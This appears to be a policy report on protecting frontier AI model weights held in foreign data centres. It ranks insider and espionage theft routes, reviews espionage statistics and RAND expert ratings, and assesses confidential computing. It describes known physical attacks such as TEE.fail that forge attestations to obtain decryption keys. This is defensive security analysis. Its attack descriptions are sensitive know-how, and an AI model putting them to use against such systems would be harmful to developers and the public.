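The size of the weights would hinder a host government less than other thieves. If it controlled the building, it would not need to get a drive past the guards or finish copying before the end of a shift. It might still want to hide the theft from the developer, so records that the developer keeps in another country could deter it. IAPS is confident that weights are easier to defend than ideas, but it expects data centres outside the West to be especially vulnerable.

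The size of the weights also doesn't limit the number of copies. RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal company use, service to the public and installation on a customer's premises. Each setting may need its own copy, and each foreign site adds at least one more, but a thief needs only one of them.

### Ranking the routes for a foreign data centre

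The six routes differ in how well they suit stealing weights from a foreign site, which is separate from how likely each one is.

Of the routes compared, recruiting local staff is the most relevant to model weights. Technicians and administrators have regular access, so file size hinders them least, and the host state's intelligence service can approach them where they live. The local police may answer to the same government. This route ranks first because it suits the target, though it has no record of success. No court has tested the allegations about the Suzhou employees or about ASML's employee in China.

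Insider-assisted intrusion comes second. The hackers would still have to move a very large file, which would be harder for them than for a technician on site. But they would bring skills that a local employee may lack, and the employee could warn them if the developer became suspicious, as Safran's IT manager in Suzhou allegedly did. An intelligence service that had already recruited someone at the site could use both routes.

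Copying by departing employees is the most common route in the table, but it ranks third here. The chip engineers took documents they understood and could use in their next jobs. A data-centre technician doesn't normally work with the contents of a weights file, and a new employer that maintains servers would have no use for the file. This route is more plausible for the developer's own engineers at the site, especially those leaving for a rival laboratory or a company backed by the host state.

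Recruiting an expert ranks fourth because a recruited expert usually supplies know-how, and most of a developer's experts work in its home country. This route matters more when they visit the foreign site, because the host state can then meet them without arranging a trip. A recruiter's requests can also grow, as Xu's requests to the GE engineer did. If the developer trained new models at the site, more researchers would spend time there and this route would move up the ranking.

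Requests from former colleagues are fifth. High turnover among contractors could leave many people outside the company with friends still inside. But model weights are a far bigger thing to ask for than a look at a laptop screen. A former colleague might have more success asking for a small favour that helped someone else's operation.

Know-how that staff carry in their heads ranks last because a weights file is too large to memorize. The Samsung case, perhaps the most costly of the twelve, is therefore one of the weakest guides to weight theft. Former staff could still tell an attacker how a site operates. For theft of algorithmic insights, this know-how would rank at or near the top.

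## Estimating the risk to weights held abroad

Ranking the theft routes helps a developer decide where to look first, but it doesn't give the chance of a theft. To estimate that chance for a particular site, a developer would need to know how many people have access to the weights, how often people in such jobs try to steal or agree to help a thief, how often they succeed, and how hard a state is trying to get the weights. The developer and the site's operator could count the people with access. Everything else has to come from counts of detected thefts and from expert opinion.

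Even the number of people with access to the weights depends on whether access means only permission to open the file or also the ability to reach the servers, change their software or obtain a decryption key. Under the wider definition, the developer may not have a full list of names, because some of these people work for contractors.

### Chinese espionage cases in the United States

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, collects public reports of Chinese espionage against the United States. CSIS's *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022) listed 152 incidents, and an updated edition lists 224. Where CSIS could identify the people involved and their purpose, 49 per cent of incidents directly involved Chinese military or government employees. Another 41 per cent involved private Chinese citizens, and the remaining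 10 per cent involved others, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. Just over half of the incidents were attempts to get commercial technology, and 46 per cent involved hacking.

The share of government employees is far higher than the twelve cases compared earlier would suggest, since a court found state direction in only one of those. Much of the difference comes from how CSIS chose its cases. It looked for spying by Chinese intelligence officers and their agents, and it accepted public allegations as well as convictions. An engineer who stole files for his own start-up might not have been included.

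The total of 224 is not a count of thefts either, because one entry describes an employee who took secrets from a single company while another covers a series of attacks on 72 organisations. CSIS also left out more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese ones of stealing intellectual property, over five times the number of cases it included.

CSIS excluded espionage against other countries and against American companies and people located in China, which is the list's most serious omission for foreign data centres. Espionage at Safran's Suzhou office would be excluded on both grounds, because the company is French and the office is in China. The list therefore leaves out some of the cases most similar to that of a technician recruited at an overseas site.

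CSIS calls its list probably incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like", and it accepts that the rise in cases after 2009 may partly reflect more reporting and a government more willing to name China. The number of reported incidents fell sharply after Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 to restrict commercial espionage by their governments, then recovered within a year. If the fall was real, a political decision can change a state's espionage effort faster than one would expect from any long-run average. But American officials may also have been slower to accuse China while the agreement was new.

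CSIS concludes that nationality helps predict who will spy and that ethnicity does not. A list of spies can't establish this by itself, because it omits the many people of the same nationality who had similar access and stole nothing. For the same reason, no one can calculate from the list how often employees with access steal.

### South Korea's official counts

South Korea publishes regular official figures, though its agencies count different things. *Nearly 4 in 10 S. Korean industrial technology leaks involve semiconductors* (The Korea Herald, 2026) gives the intelligence service's count of leaks to other countries. *The Culprit is an Insider* (비즈한국) gives the police figures, and *기술유출범죄 5년새 최대…실형 27명 ‘솜방망이’* (최, 2026) gives the prosecutors' figures.

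| Agency | What it counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Service | Technology leaks abroad that it detected | 2021–2025 | 107 cases |
| Police | Technology leaks abroad | Five years to 2025 | 103 cases |
| Police | All technology leaks, at home and abroad | 2025 | 179 cases, 378 people |
| Prosecutors | All technology-leak cases they handled | 2025 | 533 cases, 1,189 people |

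The intelligence service's 107 cases included 40 in semiconductors, and 31 of the 107 involved technology that the government considers critical to national security and the economy. Prosecutors handled about three times as many cases in 2025 as the police uncovered, presumably because they also receive cases from other agencies and from earlier years. Only 27 people received prison sentences that year, so a measure of theft based on prison sentences would be a tiny fraction of the number of suspects.

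The police and the intelligence service agree closely on the five-year total of leaks abroad, but the annual number more than doubled in the police figures and barely changed in the intelligence service's. 서울신문's *中으로” 5년간 반도체 기술 40건 해외로 샜다…핵심 기술도 뚫려* (2026) reported that the intelligence service found around 20 a year throughout, despite heavier penalties. The police found 43 in the first three years, or about 14 a year, then 27 in 2024, a record at the time according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Record 'Highest Ever Arrests' for Overseas Technology Leaks*, and 33 in 2025.

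Increased police effort probably explains much of the rise. Financial News' *National Core Technology Leakage Fine 1.5 Billion → 6.5 Billion* (2025) reports that the police had found only eight overseas cases by the end of June 2025. In July a tougher law took effect and the police began a 100-day crackdown. They finished the year with 33 cases, which means they found about three times as many in the second half as in the first. Leaking itself is unlikely to have increased that much in so short a time.

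Future totals will probably rise for similar reasons. In August 2026 the police added 79 investigators for technology leaks, including those involving AI, according to *기술유출 범죄 45%↑...경찰, 전담 대응인력 79명 확충* (조, 2026). 헤럴드경제 reported that a separate technology police unit is also expanding, after a shortage of investigators slowed its cases. In September a broader espionage law gave prosecutors a new way to pursue serious thefts with foreign links, according to *Beyond North Korea, Seoul's spy law targets tech theft* (Moon, 2026). The law may also move some cases from one official category to another.

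Insiders were responsible for 148 of the 179 leak cases recorded by Korean police in 2025, or 83 per cent. This is good evidence that companies should worry about insiders, but it doesn't show what share of insiders leak. Insiders may also be easier to catch than hackers working from another country, which would raise the percentage.

Two other features of the police data make it hard to apply to AI. Small and medium-sized companies accounted for 155 of the 179 cases, whereas the companies that develop and host frontier models are mostly large and can afford more security staff. The police also counted attempts they had stopped together with completed thefts. An estimate for model weights would need to separate them, because a developer wants to know both how often people try to steal weights and how often they succeed.

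All these counts omit undetected thefts, and nobody knows how many there are. If the police catch half of all insider leaks, 148 cases imply about 300 a year, but if they catch one in twenty, the true number is nearly 3,000. Some errors inflate the counts instead, because a police case may end without charges or in an acquittal. No public database of insider incidents appears to give a yearly rate of theft per person with access.

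### RAND's expert ratings

Experts can consider operations that never became public, though they may misjudge them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways of getting closer to a model's weights and rates how feasible each was in 2024 for five classes of attacker, from amateurs (OC1) to the top operations of the most capable states (OC5). Scores rise in steps of 20 percentage points, from 1 (up to a 20 per cent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). The table gives the scores for all five human-intelligence routes and two related ones.

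| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a spy among job candidates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Using leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access that the organisation approves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Suppliers with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

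The experts thought bribery and extortion were likely to work for a criminal syndicate (OC3), whereas placing a spy in a job required the resources of a state. All five human-intelligence routes score 5 for a top intelligence service (OC5), so the ratings don't help predict which one it would choose.

States also had strong options besides human intelligence. At OC4, finding an additional, less secure copy of sensitive data scored 5, higher than bribery. Weights held in a foreign data centre could be such a copy if they were less well protected there than at home.

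To set the scores, RAND asked the experts it interviewed for initial ratings, showed them provisional results and invited corrections, and then held workshops where they could argue about the scores in person. The published numbers are a rough "center of mass" of the experts' opinions, not a mathematical average. RAND overruled experts only when known attacks contradicted them, for example if someone called an attack impossible for a group that had already carried it out.

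Most of the 32 experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and only two specialised in insider threats. Their opinions on human intelligence and physical access varied widely, and they agreed less about states than about weaker attackers. However, they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and a developer can trust that shared concern more than the difference between a score of 3 and a score of 4.

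RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if other steps remained, so a score of 5 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of losing them. If a theft needed three such steps, each independent and with a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all three would be about 34 per cent. However, each score describes a single operation, and a state can improve its chances by trying again.

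The ratings also assume the target is an average technology company with basic security, equivalent to SL1. Most informed assessments put frontier developers well above that, so the scores probably overstate an attacker's chance of success against them. The scores may understate a host state's chance, because RAND mostly had in mind a foreign government working in secret from outside. Nobody has published corrected scores for a well-defended site attacked by its host government.

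For RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead asked experts for yes-or-no judgements on whether each attack was feasible, then converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score may mean only that most experts thought an attack was possible, even if none thought it likely to work. Participants consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat, but they were considering secrets that an employee could give away in conversation.

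### An illustrative calculation

A simple example shows how much depends on the missing figures. Suppose 200 people at a hypothetical site have access to the weights for five years, or 1,000 person-years in total. Suppose also that each person has the same chance, *p*, of attempting a theft in any year, and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's.

The chance that one person makes no attempt in one year is 1 − *p*, so the chance that nobody makes an attempt in 1,000 person-years is (1 − *p*)^1000. The chance of at least one attempt is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^1000. With 20 people, the exponent falls to 100.

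| Yearly chance that one person attempts a theft | At least one attempt in five years, 200 people | At least one attempt in five years, 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1% | About 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 10% | About 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 63% | About 10% |

A manager who knew all 200 employees well could not tell whether each one's yearly chance of trying to steal the weights was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, because nearly all of them would be honest either way. But over five years, at least one attempt would be more likely than not at the higher rate and very unlikely at the lower.

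The Korean police figures don't show which value is closer. If 100,000 people in South Korea had access to secrets worth stealing, 148 insider cases in a year would be about one per 700 people. With a million such people, the rate would be about one per 7,000, and with ten million, about one per 70,000. Those rates cover almost the whole range in the table, even without allowing for undetected theft or cases involving several people. They would also be rates for Korean industry as a whole, not for data-centre technicians.

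The table covers attempts, not successful thefts. If one attempt in ten succeeded, the chance of at least one successful theft would be about the same as the figure one row higher. Stopping nine attempts out of ten therefore reduces the risk by about as much as cutting the number of people with access from 200 to 20, and a developer could do both.

Adding sites, by contrast, raises the risk. Ten data centres with 200 people each would produce 10,000 person-years in five years. Even at the middle rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one attempt across the ten sites would be about 63 per cent. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a developer that assessed each site separately could accept ten risks that each looked tolerable but together were large.

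### When a state chooses whom to approach

The calculation treats theft attempts as independent, which is reasonable for employees who decide on their own to take files to a new job. That assumption fails when an intelligence service picks a site and looks for someone there to recruit, because this raises the risk from the site's employees all at once.

This changes the result. Suppose the average yearly chance across many sites is 1 in 1,000 per person, but all the risk is at one site in ten, where a state is recruiting. At that site the chance would be 1 in 100 per person, and at least one attempt by 200 people in five years would be almost certain. At the other nine it would be zero. A site chosen at random would therefore have about a 10 per cent chance of an attempt, not the 63 per cent in the table. Using the average would overstate the risk for most developers and dangerously understate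 it for the one that had attracted a state's attention.

A state can also approach several people. If each had a 5 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one of 20 would agree would be about 64 per cent. An intelligence service would try to improve these odds by choosing people with debts, relatives it could pressure or a grievance against their employer. But anyone who refuses may report the approach, which gives the service a reason to study staff carefully and approach only a few.

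Reducing the number of people with access would still help, because a recruiter would have fewer candidates. But cutting access from 200 people to 20 might not reduce the risk tenfold, because a determined intelligence service needs to recruit only one person and could concentrate on the remaining 20.

If the host government can order staff to cooperate, *p* is of little use. Once the order arrives, the chance that even an honest technician obeys may be close to 100 per cent. The uncertainty is whether the government will give the order, and a record of employee thefts provides almost no information about that.

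### What China would gain from stealing a model

How hard a state tries to steal model weights depends on what it expects to gain. Most of the public discussion is about China. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) described China's incentives to steal American AI as mixed. Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at a Georgetown University centre, gave this testimony in April to a commission that advises Congress.

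Lohn argued that China had limited reasons to steal American AI until recently, but that leading models now offer a practical advantage in cyberattacks. Anthropic had kept Mythos from general release, so if China wanted to know what the model could do, "they have to steal it". AI companies also hold lists of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which would attract an intelligence service even if it had no interest in the models.

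Lohn's doubts stem from China's wider AI policy. American companies are racing to build the most capable models, while Chinese companies mainly try to spread cheap models that are good enough for many uses. China blocks American AI services and, as of April, had not bought the American chips that Washington had recently cleared for sale to it. Its government may fear that a foreign supplier would cut it off in a crisis, or that a foreign model contains political opinions or hidden triggers that its developer could use.

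These are stronger reasons against buying American AI than against stealing it. Nobody can cut off a stolen copy running on Chinese computers, and a government that keeps a model from the public can still give it to its hackers. Only the worry about hidden triggers applies equally to a stolen file. The incentives to steal therefore look mixed for civilian use but fairly strong for intelligence work, especially if China cannot otherwise try the model.

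Lohn's testimony doesn't cover Gulf governments that might host American models. Such a government could get much of what it wants by paying, and if its American partners caught it stealing weights, it would risk losing both the partners and its chips. But those incentives could change if Washington restricted the newest models or the partnership broke down, and by then the weights might already be in its territory.

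### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A company that wants a rival's abilities may not need the rival's weights. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory of September 2026, training on the answers of American models (distillation) is the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies say this greatly shortens development and reduces its cost. They say DeepSeek's quoted figure of $5.6 million for training a model is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data the company obtained through distillation.

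The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them. The advisory does not give the evidence for this judgment.

Distillation is attractive because a company can do it from its own offices without recruiting an insider. It may also carry less legal risk, since Lohn said in April that it was uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibited it. A Chinese company that can make a competitive product this way has less reason to bribe a technician in Abu Dhabi, so distillation may well reduce commercial demand for stolen weights.

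Distillation is a poorer substitute for theft when an intelligence service wants the model. It copies only some of a model's abilities, and the company doing it still has to train its own model on the answers. It also works only on models that the company can question, so it is little help with one that a developer keeps to itself. The agencies report that Moonshot AI took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but the advisory gives no example of a company distilling a model that was closed to customers. If distillation satisfies most of the demand for released models, thieves may concentrate on unreleased ones.

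The success of distillation could also be temporary. The agencies want American developers to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. If these measures work, distillation will become less useful and stealing the weights may become more attractive. A developer that blocks distillation should therefore not assume that demand for its model has ended.

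Distillation also shows how quickly expert ratings can become outdated. In 2024 RAND gave it a score of 2 for OC3 and OC4 attackers and 3 for OC5, while warning that such attacks could change very rapidly. Two years later, American agencies described it as the main method of a group of companies. The scores now look low, although RAND was judging how far distillation would help someone obtain a model, which is a stricter test than how far it would help a company improve its own. The ratings for bribery may be more stable, because people change more slowly than AI models, though the value of what a bribed technician could steal has grown.

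### What can be ranked without a probability

A developer can compare some choices without knowing *p*. If two versions of a site differ only in how many people have access, the one with fewer people is safer. When the risk is small and employees act independently, cutting the number of people to a tenth cuts the risk to roughly a tenth. The same reasoning favours fewer copies of the weights and fewer sites.

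It is also reasonable to compare some attackers with each other, and some models, though these comparisons depend more on judgement. A state is more likely to succeed than a criminal group, and a host state with power over the operator has advantages that other states lack. An unreleased model with strong hacking abilities is a more attractive target for an intelligence service than an older model that anyone can use. The unreleased model is not necessarily more likely to be stolen, however, because its developer may keep fewer copies and guard them better.

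This evidence doesn't support an estimate such as a 5 per cent chance that someone will steal weights from Abu Dhabi by 2031. The counts of known thefts have no matching count of people with access, so they don't give a rate of theft. RAND's ratings describe individual steps in an attack on a weakly defended company, and public evidence about motives can't be converted into a probability that a government will act. Multiplying guesses for each part would produce a falsely precise number.

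The lack of any confirmed theft doesn't set a tight upper limit on the risk either. Suppose developers had accumulated 100 site-years abroad without a theft, for example 20 sites for five years each. A yearly risk above about 3 per cent per site would then be unlikely, because it would give less than a 5 per cent chance of no thefts. But a 3 per cent yearly risk is still about 14 per cent over five years for a site, and the calculation works only if developers would have noticed every theft.

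Better estimates would require developers and cloud companies to record failed attempts as well as successful ones, along with the number of people who had access. They could give the figures to a government body or research group in confidence, so that no company had to disclose its own incidents publicly. Even pooled data would mostly improve the estimate for employees acting on their own. Learning how often states recruit such people would take much longer, and the answer could change with a new model or political crisis.

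## What confidential computing protects against

Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated during processing. It should let a foreign data centre run a model without letting its administrators read the weights. It works much less well against someone who can tamper with the machines themselves. Intel and AMD, whose processors much of the technology depends on, say publicly that they don't promise to stop such a person.

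### Running a model without showing it to the operator

Companies routinely encrypt stored files and data crossing a network, but that protection ends when a computer starts working on the data. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, explains that a customer's prompt is readable while a model processes it. The model's weights are also readable during processing. According to *Security Model*, documentation from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, the company that supplies the machine can read anything in its memory unless there is extra protection.

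There are methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judged them too immature for AI inference at full scale. Pattern Labs, a security company, is now called Irregular. The design in its paper with Anthropic decrypts the weights only inside an enclave, a protected part of the machine whose memory even the operating system cannot read. For a model served from abroad, it would work roughly like this:

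1. The developer encrypts the weights at home and sends the encrypted file to the foreign site, but keeps the key.
2. The site's operator starts an enclave containing an approved program that can load and run the model. The program holds no secrets, so the operator may read its code.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. It puts the fingerprint in a signed report, the attestation.
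4. The developer's key server at home checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. If they don't match, the server refuses to release the key.
5. If they match, the key server encrypts the key so that only that enclave can open it, and sends it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them over an encrypted link to the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run the model.

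An administrator who copied the file from the site's storage would get only the encrypted version. If the administrator changed the program to save a readable copy, the program's fingerprint would change, so the developer would not send the key.

The signature lets a developer in San Francisco check a machine in Abu Dhabi. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into its current GPUs during manufacture, and no software can read the key. The check usually happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down the model's answers. However, a machine that passes may then run for a long time without another check.

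### Who must still be trusted

The developer no longer has to trust the site's administrators with the weights, but it has to trust the chip makers more. For many of its systems, Nvidia requires a processor with Intel's or AMD's own protected mode, so a flaw in either Nvidia's chip or the processor could expose the model. The makers must also keep their signing keys secret. Someone could tamper with the hardware before it reaches the data centre, and many people handle a chip on its way to the Gulf.

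The operator also keeps some control that the developer cannot check. On Nvidia's B300 machines, the host runs the switches that connect the GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that attestation does not yet cover the switches' software or settings. Nvidia encrypts the traffic between the GPUs, so this gap alone does not reveal the weights.

An attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is safe. If the approved program has a bug that leaks weights, the fingerprint will still match and the developer will still send the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the developer and the cloud company to be able to inspect the source code. They also recommend a build process that anyone can repeat, so each side can compile the code and confirm that it produces the program in use. Kerner reported that Cohere plans to publish the software behind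 its encrypted service for outside auditors. That service mainly protects customers' data from Cohere and its cloud providers, but a developer could use the same kind of audit to protect its weights.

The developer also has to remove old versions of the program from the approved list when it finds flaws in them. Otherwise, an attacker could run a flawed version and still receive the key.

The people who control the keys have the most power over the weights. The design paper considers three places to keep the keys:

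| Where the key server runs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the cloud company's own key service | Easy to set up, with ready-made support for enclaves | The cloud company could get at the key, and so could anyone who took over the developer's administrator account |
| On a machine the developer owns | The cloud company has no control over it | The developer must build it securely and check attestations correctly |
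| Inside the enclave itself | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, since some enclaves have no permanent storage |

If the key to the model weights is kept on a machine in the developer's home country, staff at a site abroad don't have it and cannot hand it over, even under a court order. The developer could also refuse to release the key again if relations with the host state broke down, though machines that had already loaded the model might keep running it.

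RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 call for generating and storing the key in protected hardware, which suggests using the enclave. If that enclave were at the foreign site, the key would be permanently in the host state's territory. The developer could perhaps follow the recommendations without storing the key abroad by running the key server in a separate enclave at home, but the foreign machine would still need the key briefly to decrypt the weights.

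Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging every use of the key and, for especially dangerous models, keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. An unexpected request would stand out in the logs, or fail if the server was offline.

### What companies can buy in 2026

Nvidia offers confidential computing on its last three generations of data-centre chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin). The newest version can treat a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as a single protected system. This matters for frontier models, which are too large for one GPU.

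On 21 October 2026, Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run models on dedicated servers owned by someone else while managing the software themselves. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) lists Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale among the companies that support some form of Nvidia's confidential computing. The list doesn't include Oracle, which is working on Stargate UAE, but it is incomplete. It is unclear whether the Abu Dhabi campus will use the technology.

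Nvidia says that Dell and SpaceXAI already use confidential computing to protect the weights of models installed on customers' premises. Other products are at an earlier stage. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE proposed an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

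A developer whose AI chips lack this feature can instead attach them to an enclave on the main processor. This protection is weaker, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it is "not airtight", because data travels unencrypted between the enclave and the chips.

### What it costs in speed

Confidential computing slows a model mainly when data moves between chips, because the machine has to encrypt that data. Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on how the software moves data, and published measurements vary widely.

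In Nvidia's own tests, its B300 chips produced 1 to 7.5 per cent fewer tokens per second with confidential computing turned on. Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, which is near the better end of those results. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports losses on B200 chips of about 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software and 30 to 40 per cent with standard settings. For training on eight GPUs, losses were 10 to 13 per cent.

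Yin and Wang lost 13 to 27 per cent of performance on B300 chips with ordinary software. Changing one setting recovered more than half of the loss in one test. Rewriting the loading software cut the time to load a large model from 287 seconds to 8.4. Most of their figures come from single runs, so they are better evidence that the software matters than of the exact slowdown.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reported drops in speed of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent for two models on the older H100. Those percentages are relative to the slower, protected speed; relative to normal speed, the losses were about 15 and 17 per cent. The paper advises companies to set aside 15 to 25 per cent more capacity as a starting point.

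Nvidia and Confidential.ai, which employs Asad and Grunseid, both sell confidential computing and so have a reason to report small performance losses. But Yin and Wang also found that better software removes much of the loss, so a large developer with good engineers could probably keep it to a few per cent for inference. The loss could be larger for a model spread over several machines, since none of these tests used more than eight GPUs.

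Even a 3 per cent loss on a $30 billion cluster such as Stargate UAE is like leaving $900 million of equipment idle, which may be more than the developer spent on the model it is protecting. IAPS argues that companies tend to spend too little on security because some of the harm from a breach falls on competitors and national security. A developer that counted only its own losses from a breach might decide that confidential computing wasn't worth the price.

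### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

These speed tests did not check whether the protection works. Since late 2025, academic researchers have published three attacks on it, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, all of which require physical access to the server.

The Battering RAM and WireTap attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on current memory and defeated the latest protected modes from Intel and AMD. The researchers also showed that it breaks attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on those processors, SecurityWeek reported. The equipment costs about $1,000, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. That is within RAND's budget for an amateur attacker, though the work takes more skill than most amateurs have.

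The failure of attestation is the most serious result for a developer working from another country. TEE.fail can extract the secret keys that sign attestations, so a report could look genuine even though the machine behind it protected nothing. The developer's key server might then release the key that decrypts the weights, and the developer would see nothing wrong.

Both chip makers replied that such attacks are outside their threat model, the list of dangers a product is supposed to withstand. Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail did not change its earlier position on physical attacks. AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported no sign that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive.

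Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The makers can partly answer this objection, because an enclave can still stop an administrator who logs in remotely, and it is very hard to build a chip that resists someone with a laboratory and unlimited time. But their customers may not realise how much the makers have excluded. Nvidia's page promises protection "regardless of where the platform or workload is running", even though many of its systems depend on processors whose makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

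*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article on the research, found more than a dozen organisations giving confusing, misleading or false assurances. It also reported that some companies add their own protections. Meta said WhatsApp's added protections would stop attackers from using TEE.fail to impersonate its servers.

It is unclear how far the results apply to Nvidia's newest racks, which use the company's own processors instead of Intel's or AMD's. The attacks also targeted memory attached to the main processor, not the GPU's own memory. Yin and Wang explain that the GPU protects its memory with access controls instead of encryption, so the weights are stored there in readable form while the model runs. Someone who found a way to read that memory directly would not need the key.

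### Why the exclusion matters more abroad

A host government that controlled the building could give specialists as much time with a server as they needed and order the staff to keep quiet. The published attacks also require control of the server's operating system, which would be a serious obstacle for a burglar but less of one for a government that could compel the site's administrators to cooperate. The chip makers' threat models therefore exclude the attacker that a developer with weights abroad may have most reason to fear.

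RAND's standard requires protected hardware that resists physical attack for SL4 and SL5. Systems that depend on today's Intel and AMD processors cannot meet that requirement without further safeguards.

Confidential computing would still be useful in Abu Dhabi. A technician acting alone would have to tamper with a machine unnoticed and get control of its software, which is much harder than copying a file. Even a government would risk discovery by the American operator, if that operator really controlled the server halls.

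IAPS proposes several ways to improve the hardware and the buildings:

- Governments would help develop a security standard for AI data centres, starting with current best practice and rising to protection against the most capable states.
- They would fund research on chips that do not leak secrets through their power use or electromagnetic emissions. IAPS thinks today's AI chips are probably poorly defended against this, and outside researchers struggle to check because the designs are secret.
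- They would map which data-centre components come from China and move production to more trusted countries, since someone could tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation.

IAPS suggests using export licences to discourage companies from buying Chinese components. This would now have less effect in the UAE, where eight American companies can receive advanced chips without a licence. Washington could still write such conditions into its agreements with the host government.

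A developer can protect the machines it already uses without waiting for new chips. It could ask for locked server cages, seals that show if someone has opened a machine, and cameras that its own staff watch from its home country. If a machine had been opened or moved, the developer could also withhold the decryption key for the weights until its own engineers had inspected the machine. These measures would make secret theft harder, but they would not stop a government willing to take over the building.

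### The cryptography behind the signatures

Even a perfectly built enclave is secure only if nobody can break the encryption and digital signatures it depends on. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the two companies said that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect attestation. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

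Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed cryptographic breakthroughs as a risk in 2025. A weakness in the signatures could let an attacker forge an attestation without touching a machine. A weakness in the encryption could expose encrypted weights that someone had copied and stored earlier. Developers should therefore guard encrypted weights too, although a commercial rival would gain little from a model it could read only years later.

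Some of these weaknesses would be easier to repair than others. A developer can re-encrypt its weights with a stronger method, though this doesn't protect copies a thief already has. Replacing a signature method could take much longer if the method depends on a key the manufacturer fused into the chip.

### How it would fare against the six theft routes

Confidential computing would probably have stopped few, if any, of the twelve thefts and alleged thefts compared earlier, because an enclave cannot hide a document from someone who has to work with it. Weights are better suited to this protection because a server can use them without anyone reading them.

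| Route | What confidential computing would do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited local staff | Stop administrators from reading or copying usable weights | Tampering with the machines, especially with a state's help |
| Insider-assisted intrusion | Leave hackers on the site's network with an encrypted file | Flaws in the approved program; attacks on the key server |
| Departing-employee copying | Stop data-centre staff from taking a usable copy to a new job | The developer's own staff, if they can read the weights elsewhere |
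| Recruited expert | Little, since the expert mainly supplies know-how | Advice on the system's weak points |
| Former-colleague request | Prevent a technician from handing over usable weights as a favour | Requests to people who control the keys |
| Carried know-how | Nothing | Everything that staff remember or write down |

Confidential computing is most useful against the recruitment of local staff, the method best suited to stealing weights held abroad. The IT manager in Suzhou whom prosecutors accuse of helping Chinese intelligence was responsible for the whole office's security. With confidential computing in place, a manager with the same job at a data centre could still warn hackers about an investigation, but could not give them readable weights just by using an administrator's password.

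Confidential computing also limits what a host government can get by issuing an order. If the government seized the storage drives, it would find only encrypted files. But it could still use the model like any other customer, and confidential computing does not prevent distillation, which means training another model on the outputs.

Confidential computing protects least against the developer's own authorised staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can change the rules for releasing the key can in effect decrypt the weights, and they include recruited insiders among the risks. An employee could also take a copy that was never in an enclave, since training normally produces unencrypted weights. A careless backup of those weights could undo the protection at every foreign site.

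Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that developers of the most dangerous models might keep the weights even from themselves. They could train the model inside enclaves, or encrypt the finished weights and destroy every readable copy. Using enclaves would slow training, by 10 to 13 per cent if Asad and Grunseid's result held for much larger systems. Both options would make research harder, because people who study a model's inner workings need access to its weights.

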